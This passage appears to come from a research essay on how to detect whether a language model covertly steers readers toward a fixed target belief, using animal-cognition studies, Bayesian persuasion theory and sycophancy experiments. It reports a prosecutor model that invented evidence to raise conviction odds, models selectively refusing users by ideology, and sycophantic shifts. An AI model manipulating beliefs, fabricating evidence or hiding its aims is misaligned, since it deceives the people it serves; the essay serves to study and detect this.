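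But a chimpanzee could produce much the same results by following a simple rule, such as calling at snakes unless it has just heard another chimpanzee's snake call. Crockford and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out learned associations. They also suggest that the chimpanzees may have perceived the absent animal as being in danger, without representing what it knew. The best reply is that ignorance had a similar effect in both experiments, although the chimpanzees could see evidence of it in one and only hear evidence of it in the other, so a rule about a single cue would not explain both. A test of a language model can likewise express the same starting belief in several ways. If only the phrase "I doubt that" changes the text, the model is probably responding to the phrase rather than the belief.

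Other researchers have repeated the snake experiment with chimpanzees at Taï and bonobos at LuiKotale (*Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos*). In *The motivation to inform others*, Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024) cite similar results in bonobos and a second chimpanzee population, but they raise the further objection that wild chimpanzees differ in their experience of snakes, and an experienced animal may have learned that bites follow when others walk toward a snake. They also cite an experiment with a moving model snake in which chimpanzees called no more in company than alone.

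Taylor and colleagues therefore used a threat that no chimpanzee in the group could have known, a large mechanical spider. Nine adult males first saw it alone. The second time, five had at least one other chimpanzee nearby and four were alone again. The five with company looked at the spider for an average of 18.8 seconds, compared with 9.75 seconds for the four who were alone. The number who called rose from two to three among the five with company and fell from three to one among the four alone, but this difference was not statistically significant.

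Besides its small sample, this experiment has two problems. The researchers couldn't assign the animals at random, so they put the males that were often alone in the group that stayed alone. And every audience was ignorant of the spider, so the longer looks may have been a response to company rather than to the audience's ignorance. A test of a language model would make the same mistake if it compared a reader who states a belief with one who states none, since the text could differ merely because one reader stated an opinion. It is better to compare readers who differ only in which belief they state.

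### Stopping, repeating and switching

According to *Thirty years of great ape gestures*, researchers identified intentional signals by checking whether an animal repeated an act toward a recipient until it got a particular response, and then stopped. Stopping is as informative as persisting, because an animal that gestures whenever it is excited will also persist but has no reason to stop when the recipient gives that response.

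Cartmill and Byrne (2007), in *Orangutans Modify Their Gestural Signaling According to Their Audience's Comprehension*, added a condition between success and failure. Six adult female orangutans in two zoos each took part three times. A keeper sat facing the cage with two foods out of the orangutan's reach, one it liked (bread or bananas) and one it normally ignored (leeks or celery). The orangutans signalled for the food they liked by reaching, clapping, blowing raspberries and so on. Whatever they did, the keeper sat still for 30 seconds, then handed over all of the food they liked, half of it, or the food they normally ignored, and sat still for another minute.

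After getting all the good food, five of the six orangutans stopped signalling, and the sixth made one more attempt. All six kept signalling after getting half the good food or the wrong food. With half the food, they gestured more and repeated gestures they had already used. With the wrong food, they mostly avoided repetition and tried more kinds of gesture, including more that they had not used before. Cartmill and Byrne compare this to charades, where a player repeats a clue if the guesses are getting close and tries another if they are far off.

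The study addresses two simple explanations. The orangutans who had half the food to eat kept gesturing, which counts against the idea that eating interrupted the gestures. The gaps between gestures tended to grow longer as the keeper sat still, which looks more like loss of interest than repetition out of frustration. The p-values for the comparisons between half and wrong food were 0.03 or 0.04. With six animals, 0.03 is about as low as the test can go, even if all six differ in the same direction.

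The more serious objection is that the keeper's apparent understanding never varied separately from the food. An orangutan could follow the rule "repeat what you were doing if some good food arrives, and otherwise try something else" without any idea of what the keeper has understood.

The three outcomes also apply well to a conversation with a language model. Suppose the model is steering the doubter from 0.2 toward 0.7. If the doubter reports 0.45 after the first message, we would expect the model to develop the argument that worked. If the doubter still reports 0.2, we would expect it to try a different one. An honest teacher might do both, so the most useful case is a doubter who reports 0.7. A model with a target of 0.7 should then stop adding support for the claim, whereas a model that pushes the same way whatever the doubter reports should continue. The doubter should ask for more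 information at every stage, because otherwise the model may stop only because the conversation seems to be over.

### Children who have to persuade a parent

Chimpanzees and orangutans may respond to what others know or want, but the test for language models concerns what readers believe. In 2000, Karen Bartsch and Kamala London studied how children choose arguments to suit a listener's beliefs. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a project with this kind of design, in which participants create or select an argument for a scenario, such as a child trying to persuade a parent to buy an animal. A parent who thinks the animal would be noisy calls for a different argument from one who thinks it would be dirty.

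In *Use of information on belief in creating a persuasive argument*, Kołodziejczyk used picture stories of this type with 253 children aged 4 to 8. Older children used more arguments that addressed the parent's belief. So did children who did better on false-belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that someone can believe something untrue. This suggests that children draw on an understanding of other minds when they persuade. But both abilities improve during childhood, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment that changed children's understanding would provide.

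A child might also succeed by matching words. If the parent says "noisy", the child can pick the argument with "quiet" in it without thinking about what the parent believes. Nobody measured whether the arguments worked, since the parent was a character in a story. The task therefore shows whether children adapt an argument to a belief, but not whether they adapt it by the right amount to bring the parent to a particular belief. The researchers also gave the children their goal, whereas an experimenter studying a language model is trying to find the model's goal.

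Adapting to a listener doesn't imply a wish to persuade them. Bass, Gopnik and colleagues (2019) point out that good teaching requires considering what the learner knows. *Children's Developing Theory of Mind and Pedagogical Evidence Selection* reports their three experiments, with 205 participants, on whether preschoolers do this when they choose evidence to teach with.

### Why observers miss control

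*Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that people can judge what a model is trying to do just by reading its replies. Viewers watched a 32-second video of two hands moving pens on a whiteboard, with a pair of knotted rubber bands stretched between the pens, and had to guess the instructions given to the person on the left. That person had been told to keep the knot over a dot, and so had to make an equal and opposite movement whenever the person on the right moved their pen.

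None of the 102 people in the first study guessed correctly. Many thought that the person was drawing something, while others thought that the person was copying their partner or doing the opposite. In the second study, which was online, 13% of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before guessed correctly. In a third study, five of 40 viewers told to watch the knot gave the correct answer, compared with four of 39 told to watch the pen. In the first two studies, most people found the correct answer believable once they heard it.

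All three studies used the same video, which showed a pen on a whiteboard, and that setup suggests drawing. But Willett and colleagues note that most observers also misjudged the intention in two earlier experiments with other tracking tasks.

The answer "do the opposite" is the most relevant to language models. If a model were steering readers toward a middling belief, someone who compared its replies might conclude that it argues against whatever its readers think. Its replies to the believer at 0.8 can't distinguish these explanations, because a contrarian model and a model with a target of 0.7 would both raise doubts for that reader. Replies to a reader at 0.6 can, because a contrarian model would push that reader down, while a model with a target of 0.7 would push them up.

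Willett and colleagues got better results from a computer model than from their viewers. The model was built only to keep the knot at a set position, and its pen movements correlated 0.98 with the person's, including where the pen drew kangaroos. The set position that fit best was slightly to one side of the dot. The researchers realised that the person was looking at the board from an angle, so the knot appeared to be over the dot when it wasn't. An experimenter could estimate a language model's target in the same way, though the estimate would shift if the model misjudged its readers.

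Watching can fail to reveal intention even when the observer knows what to look for. In the web demonstration *Detection of Intention*, three cars follow a red car along the same path, but only one is following it on purpose. Viewers can't tell which until they move the red car off its path and see which one turns.

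## What compensation looks like in numbers

A simple model of compensation needs four quantities. Every belief in it is in log-odds, so 0 stands for a probability of 0.5. Let $b$ be the reader's starting belief and $T$ the target state. The gain $g$ is how strongly the language model's text reacts to the distance between the two, so the push is $g(T-b)$. The responsiveness $k$ is how far one unit of push moves this particular reader, and it equals 1 for a standard reader. The endpoint is then

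$$e = b + kg(T-b) = (1-kg)\,b + kgT.$$

The coefficient of $b$, $1-kg$, is the endpoint slope. If one reader starts one unit above another, the first finishes $1-kg$ units above the second.

Under a constant push, the text pushes every reader by the same amount $c$. The endpoint is $b + kc$, so the slope is 1 and readers stay as far apart as they began. Under accommodation, the push has the same sign as the reader's leaning. A push of $ab$, with $a$ positive, gives an endpoint of $(1+ka)b$ and a slope above 1. If $a$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 1, the doubter goes from 0.2 to 0.11 and the believer from 0.8 to 0.89, while the undecided reader does not move. Under full compensation, $kg = 1$, so the slope is 0 and every reader finishes at $T$.

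Partial compensation falls in between. With a target of 0.9 and $kg = 0.5$, the three readers finish at 0.60, 0.75 and 0.86. An experimenter can still recover the target from these endpoints, because it is the one starting belief that the text would leave unchanged. If a line fitted to the endpoints in log-odds has intercept $\alpha$ and slope $s$, the target is $T = \alpha/(1-s)$. Here $T$ is 1.10/0.5 = 2.20, the log-odds of 0.9. As the slope approaches 1, the estimate becomes useless because small errors in the slope change it greatly. With an intercept of 0.11, a slope of 0.95 gives a target of 0.90, while a slope of 0.98 gives 0.996.

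If $kg$ is above 1, the model overcorrects, so the slope is negative and the doubter ends up more convinced than the believer. With a target of 0.7 and $kg = 1.5$, the doubter finishes at 0.88 and the believer at 0.64. This can't happen in the equations for the cursor-tracking task. There the person corrects errors as they arise, so more gain always brings the cursor closer to the target.

If the reader reports a new belief after each message and the model reacts with the same gain each time, the slope after $n$ messages is $(1-kg)^n$. With $kg = 0.5$, the slope falls from 0.5 after one message to 0.125 after three.

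### Why probabilities bunch together

The table uses three standard readers and a target of 0.9, which is 2.20 in log-odds. Under full compensation, the model has to push each reader the whole distance from their starting belief to the target. The last column shows what happens if every reader instead gets a constant push of 3 in log-odds. The table also includes a fourth reader, at 0.97, who is discussed later.

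| Starting belief | Push needed to reach 0.9 | Endpoint after a constant push of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +3.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | +2.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | +0.81 | 0.99 |
| 0.97 | −1.28 | 0.998 |

To reach 0.9, the doubter needs evidence that is 36 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while the believer needs evidence that is only 2.25 times as likely.

The constant push also brings the doubter and the believer closer together in probability, from 0.6 apart to about 0.15, but they stay 2.77 apart in log-odds. The gap in probability shrinks because both have moved to a part of the scale where a large difference in log-odds makes a small difference in probability. Convergence on a bounded scale is therefore not evidence of compensation by itself.

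The choice of units therefore matters for existing measures. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) regressed the change in a model's belief on its starting belief, both in probabilities, which gives a score equal to the endpoint slope minus 1. The paper used this score to test whether models entrench their first opinions as they reason, and it was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. Most of these scores were below 0.15 per reasoning step, so saturation was probably a small problem. For the three readers who got the constant push, however, the slope in probabilities is about 0.26 and the score is −0.74, so an experimenter would see strong convergence even though every reader got the same text.

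Log-odds fix this, but they magnify small rounding errors near the ends of the scale, which can then dominate the result. Someone who reports whole percentages can't distinguish 0.99 from 0.995, but the two are 0.7 apart in log-odds, nearly as far as the believer has to move to reach 0.9. It is therefore better to choose claims and starting beliefs that leave most endpoints between about 0.1 and 0.9.

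There is also a limit to how far one text can move a reader. Suppose nothing the model can write pushes a standard reader by more than 2. The doubter then finishes at 0.65, the undecided reader at 0.88 and the believer at 0.9. The first two both get the maximum push, so the slope between them is 1, as it would be under a constant push. A model with a fixed target can therefore look as if it had none when readers start too far from that target.

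### Readers who start beyond the target

All three original readers start below 0.9, so a persuader would try to raise their belief whether it was aiming for 0.9 or for as much belief as possible. Only the strength of the text could distinguish the two aims, and strength can be an unreliable sign if a persuader who wants as much belief as possible has a reason to hold back.

Suppose a persuader values the reader's final probability $p$ and loses $c$ for every unit of push, perhaps because one-sided text risks a penalty. With $k = 1$, a little more push raises $p$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$, so the persuader stops when

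$$p(1-p) = c.$$

If $c$ is 0.09, the persuader stops at 0.9. This stopping point doesn't depend on the starting belief, so the doubter, the undecided reader and the believer all finish at 0.9 and receive exactly the pushes in the table. The endpoint slope is 0, even though the persuader always prefers more belief to less.

The reader at 0.97 distinguishes a persuader from a model with a target. Another unit of push would add less than 0.03 to this reader's probability and incur a penalty of 0.09, so the persuader doesn't push. A persuader with no penalty would push the reader up. Only a model with a target of 0.9 would push the reader down, by 1.28. A second reader above the target would strengthen the evidence, because the downward push should grow with distance from the target. A reader at 0.99 would need a push of −2.40.

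*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* describes a similar persuader, a prosecutor model rewarded mainly for raising a simulated juror's probability of conviction. In some runs the researchers also subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy the model used, such as inventing evidence. Without that penalty, and with a juror who started at 0.1, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of two models, leaving the juror at about 0.96. The trained model invented evidence in nearly all of these games, compared with 73% for a model trained against a juror who started at 0.5. These models were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show one model adjusting to its reader. Compensation predicts stronger tactics for more doubtful readers, but here they came from a reward for as much belief as possible. No juror started nearly certain of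 guilt, where a fixed target would have required a push toward acquittal.

### Slopes that come from the reader

So far the readers have added the push to their starting belief, as Bayes' rule requires. Real readers may give their starting belief too little weight. A standard way to describe this is Grether's model, which Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used to make language models imitate different kinds of judges. It puts separate weights on the starting belief and on the evidence. In log-odds, with $w$ as the weight on the starting belief,

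$$e = wb + kg(T-b),$$

so the endpoint slope is $w - kg$. A slope of 0.7 could mean that a Bayesian reader received partly compensating text, or that a reader with a $w$ of 0.7 received the same text as everyone else.

The second possibility is realistic. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated $w$ at 0.681 from experiments with people, who also gave new evidence more than twice the weight that Bayes' rule allows. Simulated readers may be worse. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), language models that had only been pre-trained moved their log-odds in the right direction when told a base rate, but by only 6 to 51% as much as an ideal observer would. If such a model played the readers, identical text could produce a slope as low as 0.06, which would look like almost perfect compensation. Post-trained models gave more extreme answers, and most also gave the base rate more relative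 weight.

An experimenter can try to give the simulated reader equations for updating its beliefs. Cheng and colleagues found that large models could follow the equations fairly well from a prompt, but small ones couldn't. Training helped the small models, but their beliefs still missed the correct answer by 0.17 to 0.23 on average when the researchers used weights outside the training range. Large models also broke Bayes' rule in a way that changes $k$. Given the same evidence, they convicted more often when the pieces favouring conviction came first, even if the prompt told them to be Bayesian.

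Random error in the reported starting beliefs also lowers the slope. If true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 1.4 in log-odds and the reporting errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, a true slope of 1 appears as 0.8. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns of this kind of bias when researchers infer an agent's beliefs from its actions or from another model's judgement. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) offers a remedy for experiments in which researchers know what the starting belief should be. It uses that value as an instrument, keeping only the part of the reported belief that the value predicts and discarding the random error. With scripted readers, the assigned belief can serve as the instrument.

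For these reasons, the right comparison is usually with the slope that the same readers show when they all get the same text, rather than with a slope of 1. The swap test provides that same-text slope.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists have worked out what a sender should do when the reader is fully Bayesian and knows how the sender operates. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and will convict if that probability reaches 0.5. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can't lie about the result of an investigation but can choose its design, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call. The judge knows the design.

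An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can at most double that, by designing the investigation to accuse every guilty defendant and each innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it accuses all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the accused are guilty, so an accusation raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent.

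Now suppose the judge starts at 0.2. There are 20 guilty defendants and 80 innocent ones, so the prosecutor can accuse only 20 of the innocent, a rate of 1/4. An accusation again leaves the judge at 0.5. The more doubtful judge gets a more careful investigation, which makes an accusation stronger evidence of guilt. If the prosecutor had kept the investigation designed for the 0.3 judge, an accusation would have raised this judge's belief only to 0.37, and the judge would have acquitted.

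This is full compensation as the linear model defines it. The likelihood ratio of an accusation is 1 divided by the false-accusation rate, so it is 7/3 for the first judge and 4 for the second. On the log-odds scale, the pushes are 0.85 and 1.39, exactly the distances from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5.

The common endpoint comes from the judge's threshold for conviction, not from any particular belief the prosecutor wants the judge to hold. A judge who starts at 0.6 will convict anyway, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor can gain nothing by giving such a judge information. A sender who wanted the judge to be at 0.5 would try to lower that belief. So here too, the sender's response to a reader who starts beyond the target helps show whether the sender is aiming for a fixed belief.

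### What a knowing reader rules out

In the example, the judge at 0.3 finishes at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.3, where the judge began. The judge at 0.2 finishes at 0.5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise at 0, which averages 0.2. This holds for every design. If $C$ is the claim and $m$ is a message the reader might receive, then

$$\sum_m P(m)\,P(C \mid m) = \sum_m P(C, m) = P(C).$$

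The left side is the average endpoint and the right side is the starting belief. Intuitively, a reader who expects to be more convinced after the next message should already be more convinced. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) adds the converse, that for any spread of endpoints with the right average, there is a signal that produces it. Bayesian reading therefore imposes only the averaging constraint, which applies to probabilities and generally not to log-odds.

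A text therefore cannot always push such a reader upward by 3. A reader who knows that the model would have written an equally positive text whether or not the claim was true learns nothing from it.

A fixed target is also hard to reach. Suppose the target is 0.7. A sender can bring the doubter there at most 2 times in 7, because the doubter's average endpoint has to stay at 0.2 and no endpoint can be below 0. For the undecided reader, the limit is 5 times in 7. For the believer, it is two thirds of the time, and reaching that limit requires the believer to end up certain of the claim the rest of the time.

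If the sender dislikes large misses, it may be best to say nothing. Let $p_0$ be the starting probability, $p$ the endpoint and $p^*$ the target. Since the average of $p$ is $p_0$, the average squared miss is

$$E\big[(p-p^*)^2\big] = (p_0-p^*)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

Information can only add to the second term. This is a case of Kamenica and Gentzkow's result that a sender should reveal nothing if the sender's payoff is a concave function of the reader's belief. So a model that steers everyone to 0.7 must rely on readers who don't know its policy or don't update as Bayesians.

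Most people who use chatbots don't know how the model chooses what to tell them. Suppose the judge, who starts with a belief of 0.3, thinks the investigation accuses a quarter of innocent defendants when it really accuses 3/7 of them. An accusation then raises the judge's belief to 0.63, and the average final belief is 0.38 instead of 0.3. Wording can also shift the average, because *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) defines framing as a message that may change the reader's belief in a non-Bayesian way.

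The constraint is also easy to misapply to experiments because it holds on average over whether the claim is true, weighted by the reader's own probabilities. If the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor's investigation always accuses, and both judges finish at 0.5 every time. An experimenter who used only this case would find an endpoint slope of 0 even with perfectly Bayesian readers who know the policy. Checking the constraint requires many claims, some true and some false, for which the readers' starting beliefs are about right on average.

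Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender has to commit to a policy before learning the facts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that this requirement doesn't fit language models that give advice, which usually write after seeing the relevant information and can't bind themselves to a policy that someone else has verified. A model's weights fix its policy in a sense, but its readers can't inspect that policy. Economists call the alternative cheap talk, in which the adviser can send any message without penalty. A reader who knows the adviser's slant then discounts the advice, and only vague messages remain credible. On a scale from 0 to 1, an adviser who wants the reader's estimate to be 0.04 too high can make at most four distinguishable statements, and one who wants it 0.12 too high can make at most two.

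*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) proves that a sender who makes no commitment, and so can secretly run several experiments and withhold some of the results, may still do as well as Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender. This mainly requires that the sender can always run at least one experiment and that the reader can respond to silence with an action that punishes the sender. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication gives the sender more than their solution does.

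### Language models in the prosecutor's place

Researchers have given language models versions of this problem, but apparently not in a way that would reveal compensation. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues had models play the prosecutor and the judge in ordinary language. The prosecutor chose which existing evidence to present, and an algorithm repeatedly revised both players' prompts to improve their results. The prosecutor models learned to report guilty defendants accurately and to misdescribe some innocent ones, broadly in line with the theory. After ten rounds of revision, neither side could gain much by changing its strategy.

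The judge always started with a 0.3 probability that the defendant was guilty. Li and colleagues also tested a professor who writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. The same formula gives an optimal rate of 1/2 for praising weak students, compared with 3/7 for accusing innocent defendants. That difference is too small to be useful, and the scenario changes along with the starting belief.

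*Information Bargaining* (2025) used 62 persuasion problems with known answers to screen five models. Two of them, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, passed because their answers correlated well enough with the theory. This suggests that some models could work out a compensating policy in 2025, and current ones are probably better at it. We can't tell from this result whether any model follows such a policy when nobody has given it the problem.

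*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* compared readers with different starting beliefs. A model played the reader and gave its opinion on a seven-point scale, and the researchers estimated its confidence in the claim by sampling its answers. Readers with medium to high confidence generally moved further and finished higher than less confident readers, even though readers near the top of the scale have less room to move. That is closer to accommodation's slope than to a slope of 0. But the persuader was trying to maximize support, so the result is not evidence about whether a model with a fixed target would compensate.

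A direct test would vary only the judge's starting belief. With a threshold of 0.5, the optimal false-accusation rate equals the judge's starting odds of guilt, so it should be 1/4 for a judge who starts at 0.2, 3/7 at 0.3 and 2/3 at 0.4. If the judge starts at 0.6, a prosecutor who only wants convictions has no reason to reveal anything, but a sender that wants to bring the judge to 0.5 as often as possible would raise doubts about every innocent defendant and two thirds of the guilty ones.

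## Varying what readers believe and what the model can know of it

In the courtroom example, an experimenter can lower the judge's starting belief from 0.3 to 0.2 and change nothing else. Changing only the belief is harder when readers write in ordinary language. Someone who tells a chatbot "I run a company, and I'm certain that working from home lowers output" reveals a belief, a job, a confident tone and perhaps a wish. If the model's answer changes, any of these could be the reason.

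### Measured and assigned beliefs

One approach is to find people who already disagree and measure their beliefs. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. Two models then explained policies with and without each student's chat history, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own politics.

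These histories are more realistic than any script could be, but people with different politics also ask about different things and write differently. Simply having a history may also affect a model's answers. In a separate test on personal advice, Jain and colleagues gave models long conversations that had nothing to do with the user. Advice that didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong became 15 percentage points more likely from Llama 4 Scout and 9 points more likely from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers in a compensation test should therefore have histories of similar length.

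Random assignment avoids most of these problems. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations between AI systems and scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Assigning a belief to a real person is harder. An experimenter could give some people an article supporting the claim and others an article against it, but the groups would then differ in what they had read as well as what they believed.

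It also matters whether the reader is a scripted program, a person or a model playing a person. A scripted program starts with exactly the belief it is given and updates by a known rule, but it responds only to what that rule covers. People respond to charm, repetition and politeness as well as to evidence. Models playing people are cheap to run and write fluently, but the beliefs they report may not be valid.

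### One belief in many wordings

The prompts in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) show how much a single sentence can vary. The person who favours an answer may be the user, a stranger or a professor. The professor may say the answer is right, insist that it is, or only hope it is. In one version, the user claims to know the answer but admits to being nearly always wrong about such things.

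That version addresses an important confound, since a stated belief is also testimony. If the believer seems well informed, a model may reasonably treat their confidence as evidence and write a more favourable text, which would look like accommodation and could hide compensation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) separates accommodation from this use of evidence by attributing the same wrong answer to the user, a third party, an expert or a reference work, sometimes with a stated reliability of 20, 50 or 90%. In our example, the doubter could mention that a stranger believes the claim. A model that treats opinions as evidence should respond to the stranger's opinion as well as the doubter's, while a model that steers the reader should respond mainly to the doubter's.

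Tone is another confound. *SWAY* (2026) cites evidence that phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think" can significantly alter a model's output, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. People usually express strong beliefs in confident language, so the experimenter has to vary tone and belief separately. One reader might state a fairly strong belief tentatively ("I could be wrong, but I'd say it's about 80% likely"), while another might state uncertainty confidently ("I'm absolutely certain that nobody knows yet").

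Political or professional labels can suggest a user's belief without stating it. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels and stated opinions have the same effect. They gave 13 models news events with a stated opinion, a label for the user's political group, both or neither, and scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Models that shifted more in response to labels tended to shift less in response to opinions (rank correlation −0.76). When a user labelled as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, two models moved nearly 7 points to the right. An experimenter who used labels to convey starting beliefs might therefore be measuring a response to stereotypes.

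One of the 13 models, Kimi-K2.5, seemed at first to compensate, leaning left when users expressed right-leaning opinions and right when they expressed left-leaning ones. But when the prompt also contained a label, it moved by up to 9.3 points toward a right-leaning opinion. A fixed target doesn't easily explain that reversal. The first result could also come from a tendency to contradict users, and the study didn't include users with mild opinions, whose results could have distinguished that tendency from compensation.

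### Changing a belief midway

If a reader changes their mind during a conversation, their identity and writing style stay the same. But the message that reports the new belief may also challenge what the model has just written. In one set of prompts from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, the model answers a question, then the user asks "Are you sure?" and endorses a wrong answer. The model might change its answer because of the user's belief or just because of the challenge. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites a study in which asking "are you sure?" alone flipped an average of 46% of answers across ten models.

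The comparison conversation therefore also needs a second message. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* includes a neutral second message that only asks for the final answer. An experimenter could likewise compare the doubter whose friend moved them to 0.9 with one who reports a similar talk but is still at 0.2.

### What the model can detect

A model can compensate only for what it can detect. Suppose that it doesn't know the reader's starting belief $b$ and has to use an estimate $\hat b$, so that its push is $g(T-\hat b)$. A simple assumption is that the estimate lies between the reader's real belief and the belief of an average reader, $m$:

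$$\hat b = \lambda b + (1-\lambda)m.$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the model reads the reader perfectly, and if $\lambda$ is 0, it learns nothing. The endpoint slope becomes $1-kg\lambda$.

A model that steers fully toward a target of 0.7 ($kg = 1$), but can't tell readers apart and treats them all as undecided, gives everyone the same push of 0.85. The doubter finishes at 0.37, the undecided reader at 0.70 and the believer at 0.90. The slope is 1, as it would be under a constant push, even though the model has a target.

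Partial detection also makes the slope misleading. A model that detects readers' beliefs half as well as it could ($\lambda = 0.5$) and corrects the full distance has the same slope as one that detects them perfectly but corrects only half the distance. To separate these cases, the experimenter can ask the model to guess each reader's belief and estimate $\lambda$ from how closely the guesses follow the real beliefs. If the slope is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, then $kg$ is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, so compensation is strong even though the result looks almost null.

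Timoneda's conversations ended with a check of this kind, in which the user asked the system to guess their ideology on a scale from 0 to 10. Because the question came last, it couldn't influence the earlier answers. Timoneda also included a topic with no stakes, pineapple on pizza. Every system accommodated the user on that topic, so a system's restraint on abortion wasn't due to a general inability to adapt. (Some systems also refused selectively. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else. A test that dropped refusals would then compare readers who were no longer alike.)

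A model may be able to infer a reader's belief even when the prompt doesn't state it. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models reliably identified people's politics from forum posts, even when the discussion wasn't explicitly political. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) relied on this kind of inference by giving ChatGPT personas with no stated politics and comparing its responses.

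Detection was less reliable with real chat histories. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. Access to a student's history did not by itself significantly change how closely the explanations reflected the student's views. The explanations moved toward those views only when the model had inferred them accurately. This shift was accommodation rather than compensation, but compensation would also depend on accurate inference.

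A model can also detect a belief and fail to use it. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a mistaken belief. For example, a programmer whose program is running in the wrong environment asks the model to reinstall a package that is already installed. When the researchers told GPT-5.6-Sol to infer the user's beliefs and background and use them, its solutions improved by 13 points on average, to a score of 37. Telling it only to reason step by step helped much less, with an average score of 26. So if a model correctly guesses a reader's belief at the end of a conversation, it could have used that belief earlier but may not have done so.

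### MindGames

The most tightly controlled existing design is MindGames, a persuasion game in which the experimenters control both what the target knows and what the persuader can see of it. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced the game, and *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a newer model and to human targets. Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and planning theory of mind is the ability to use that understanding to change what someone thinks or does.

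The persuader and the target discuss three proposals, each of which affects three things that the target may like, dislike or be indifferent to. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, and the target lacks four. The facts are arranged so that the target initially prefers one proposal, would choose a second if it knew all nine, and will choose the persuader's favourite only if it learns a particular two of the four missing facts and not the other two.

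In the 2026 paper's worked example, the proposals concern AI policy and affect the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader wants proposal A, and the target initially prefers C.

1. The persuader discloses that A will speed up development, which the target likes.
2. The persuader discloses that C will reduce safety and control. The target now prefers A, and the persuader wins if the game ends here.
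3. If the persuader goes on to disclose that B will increase both development speed and public trust, the target switches to B, because it likes both.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the proposal that best fit its values, given what it knew. It accepted every fact it was given but was unaffected by rhetoric. It answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the revealed condition, but had to ask in the hidden condition.

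Guessing rarely works. If a persuader discloses $n$ facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

$$P = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1-2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n+\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right].$$

The first factor is the chance of disclosing neither of the two facts that would spoil the result, and the bracket is the chance of then disclosing both needed facts. The chance of winning peaks at 7.5% with six disclosures, because a persuader that makes fewer is more likely to miss a needed fact and one that makes more is more likely to reveal a harmful one. Moore and colleagues used a more generous 10% as the chance level in the first experiment and 7.5% in the later ones.

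The table gives the results of all three experiments. The questions and facts are averages per game in the hidden condition.

| Target | Persuader | Won, hidden | Won, revealed | Questions asked | Facts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | o3 | 6% | 65% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Rational program | People | 29% | 22% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
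| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Against the program, OpenAI's o3 easily beat people when it could see the target's state, but did no better than chance when it couldn't. Each figure comes from about 200 games, and 124 people took part. Revealing the target's state didn't help the people.

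The conversations suggest why o3 failed. In one hidden game, it opened by telling the target that A would speed up development and raise public trust, and repeated this twice before asking what the target valued. The target disliked both outcomes. In another hidden game, a person who won asked what the target was choosing and what it liked and disliked before bringing up any facts.

The 2025 paper has better evidence that asking was the problem. It tested o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, which won 78% of revealed games but did no better than chance in hidden ones. Hinting that the model might ask about the target's preferences didn't help. When it had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80% of hidden games, though it played only 20. The model could work out which facts to disclose once it had the information, but it didn't collect it unprompted.

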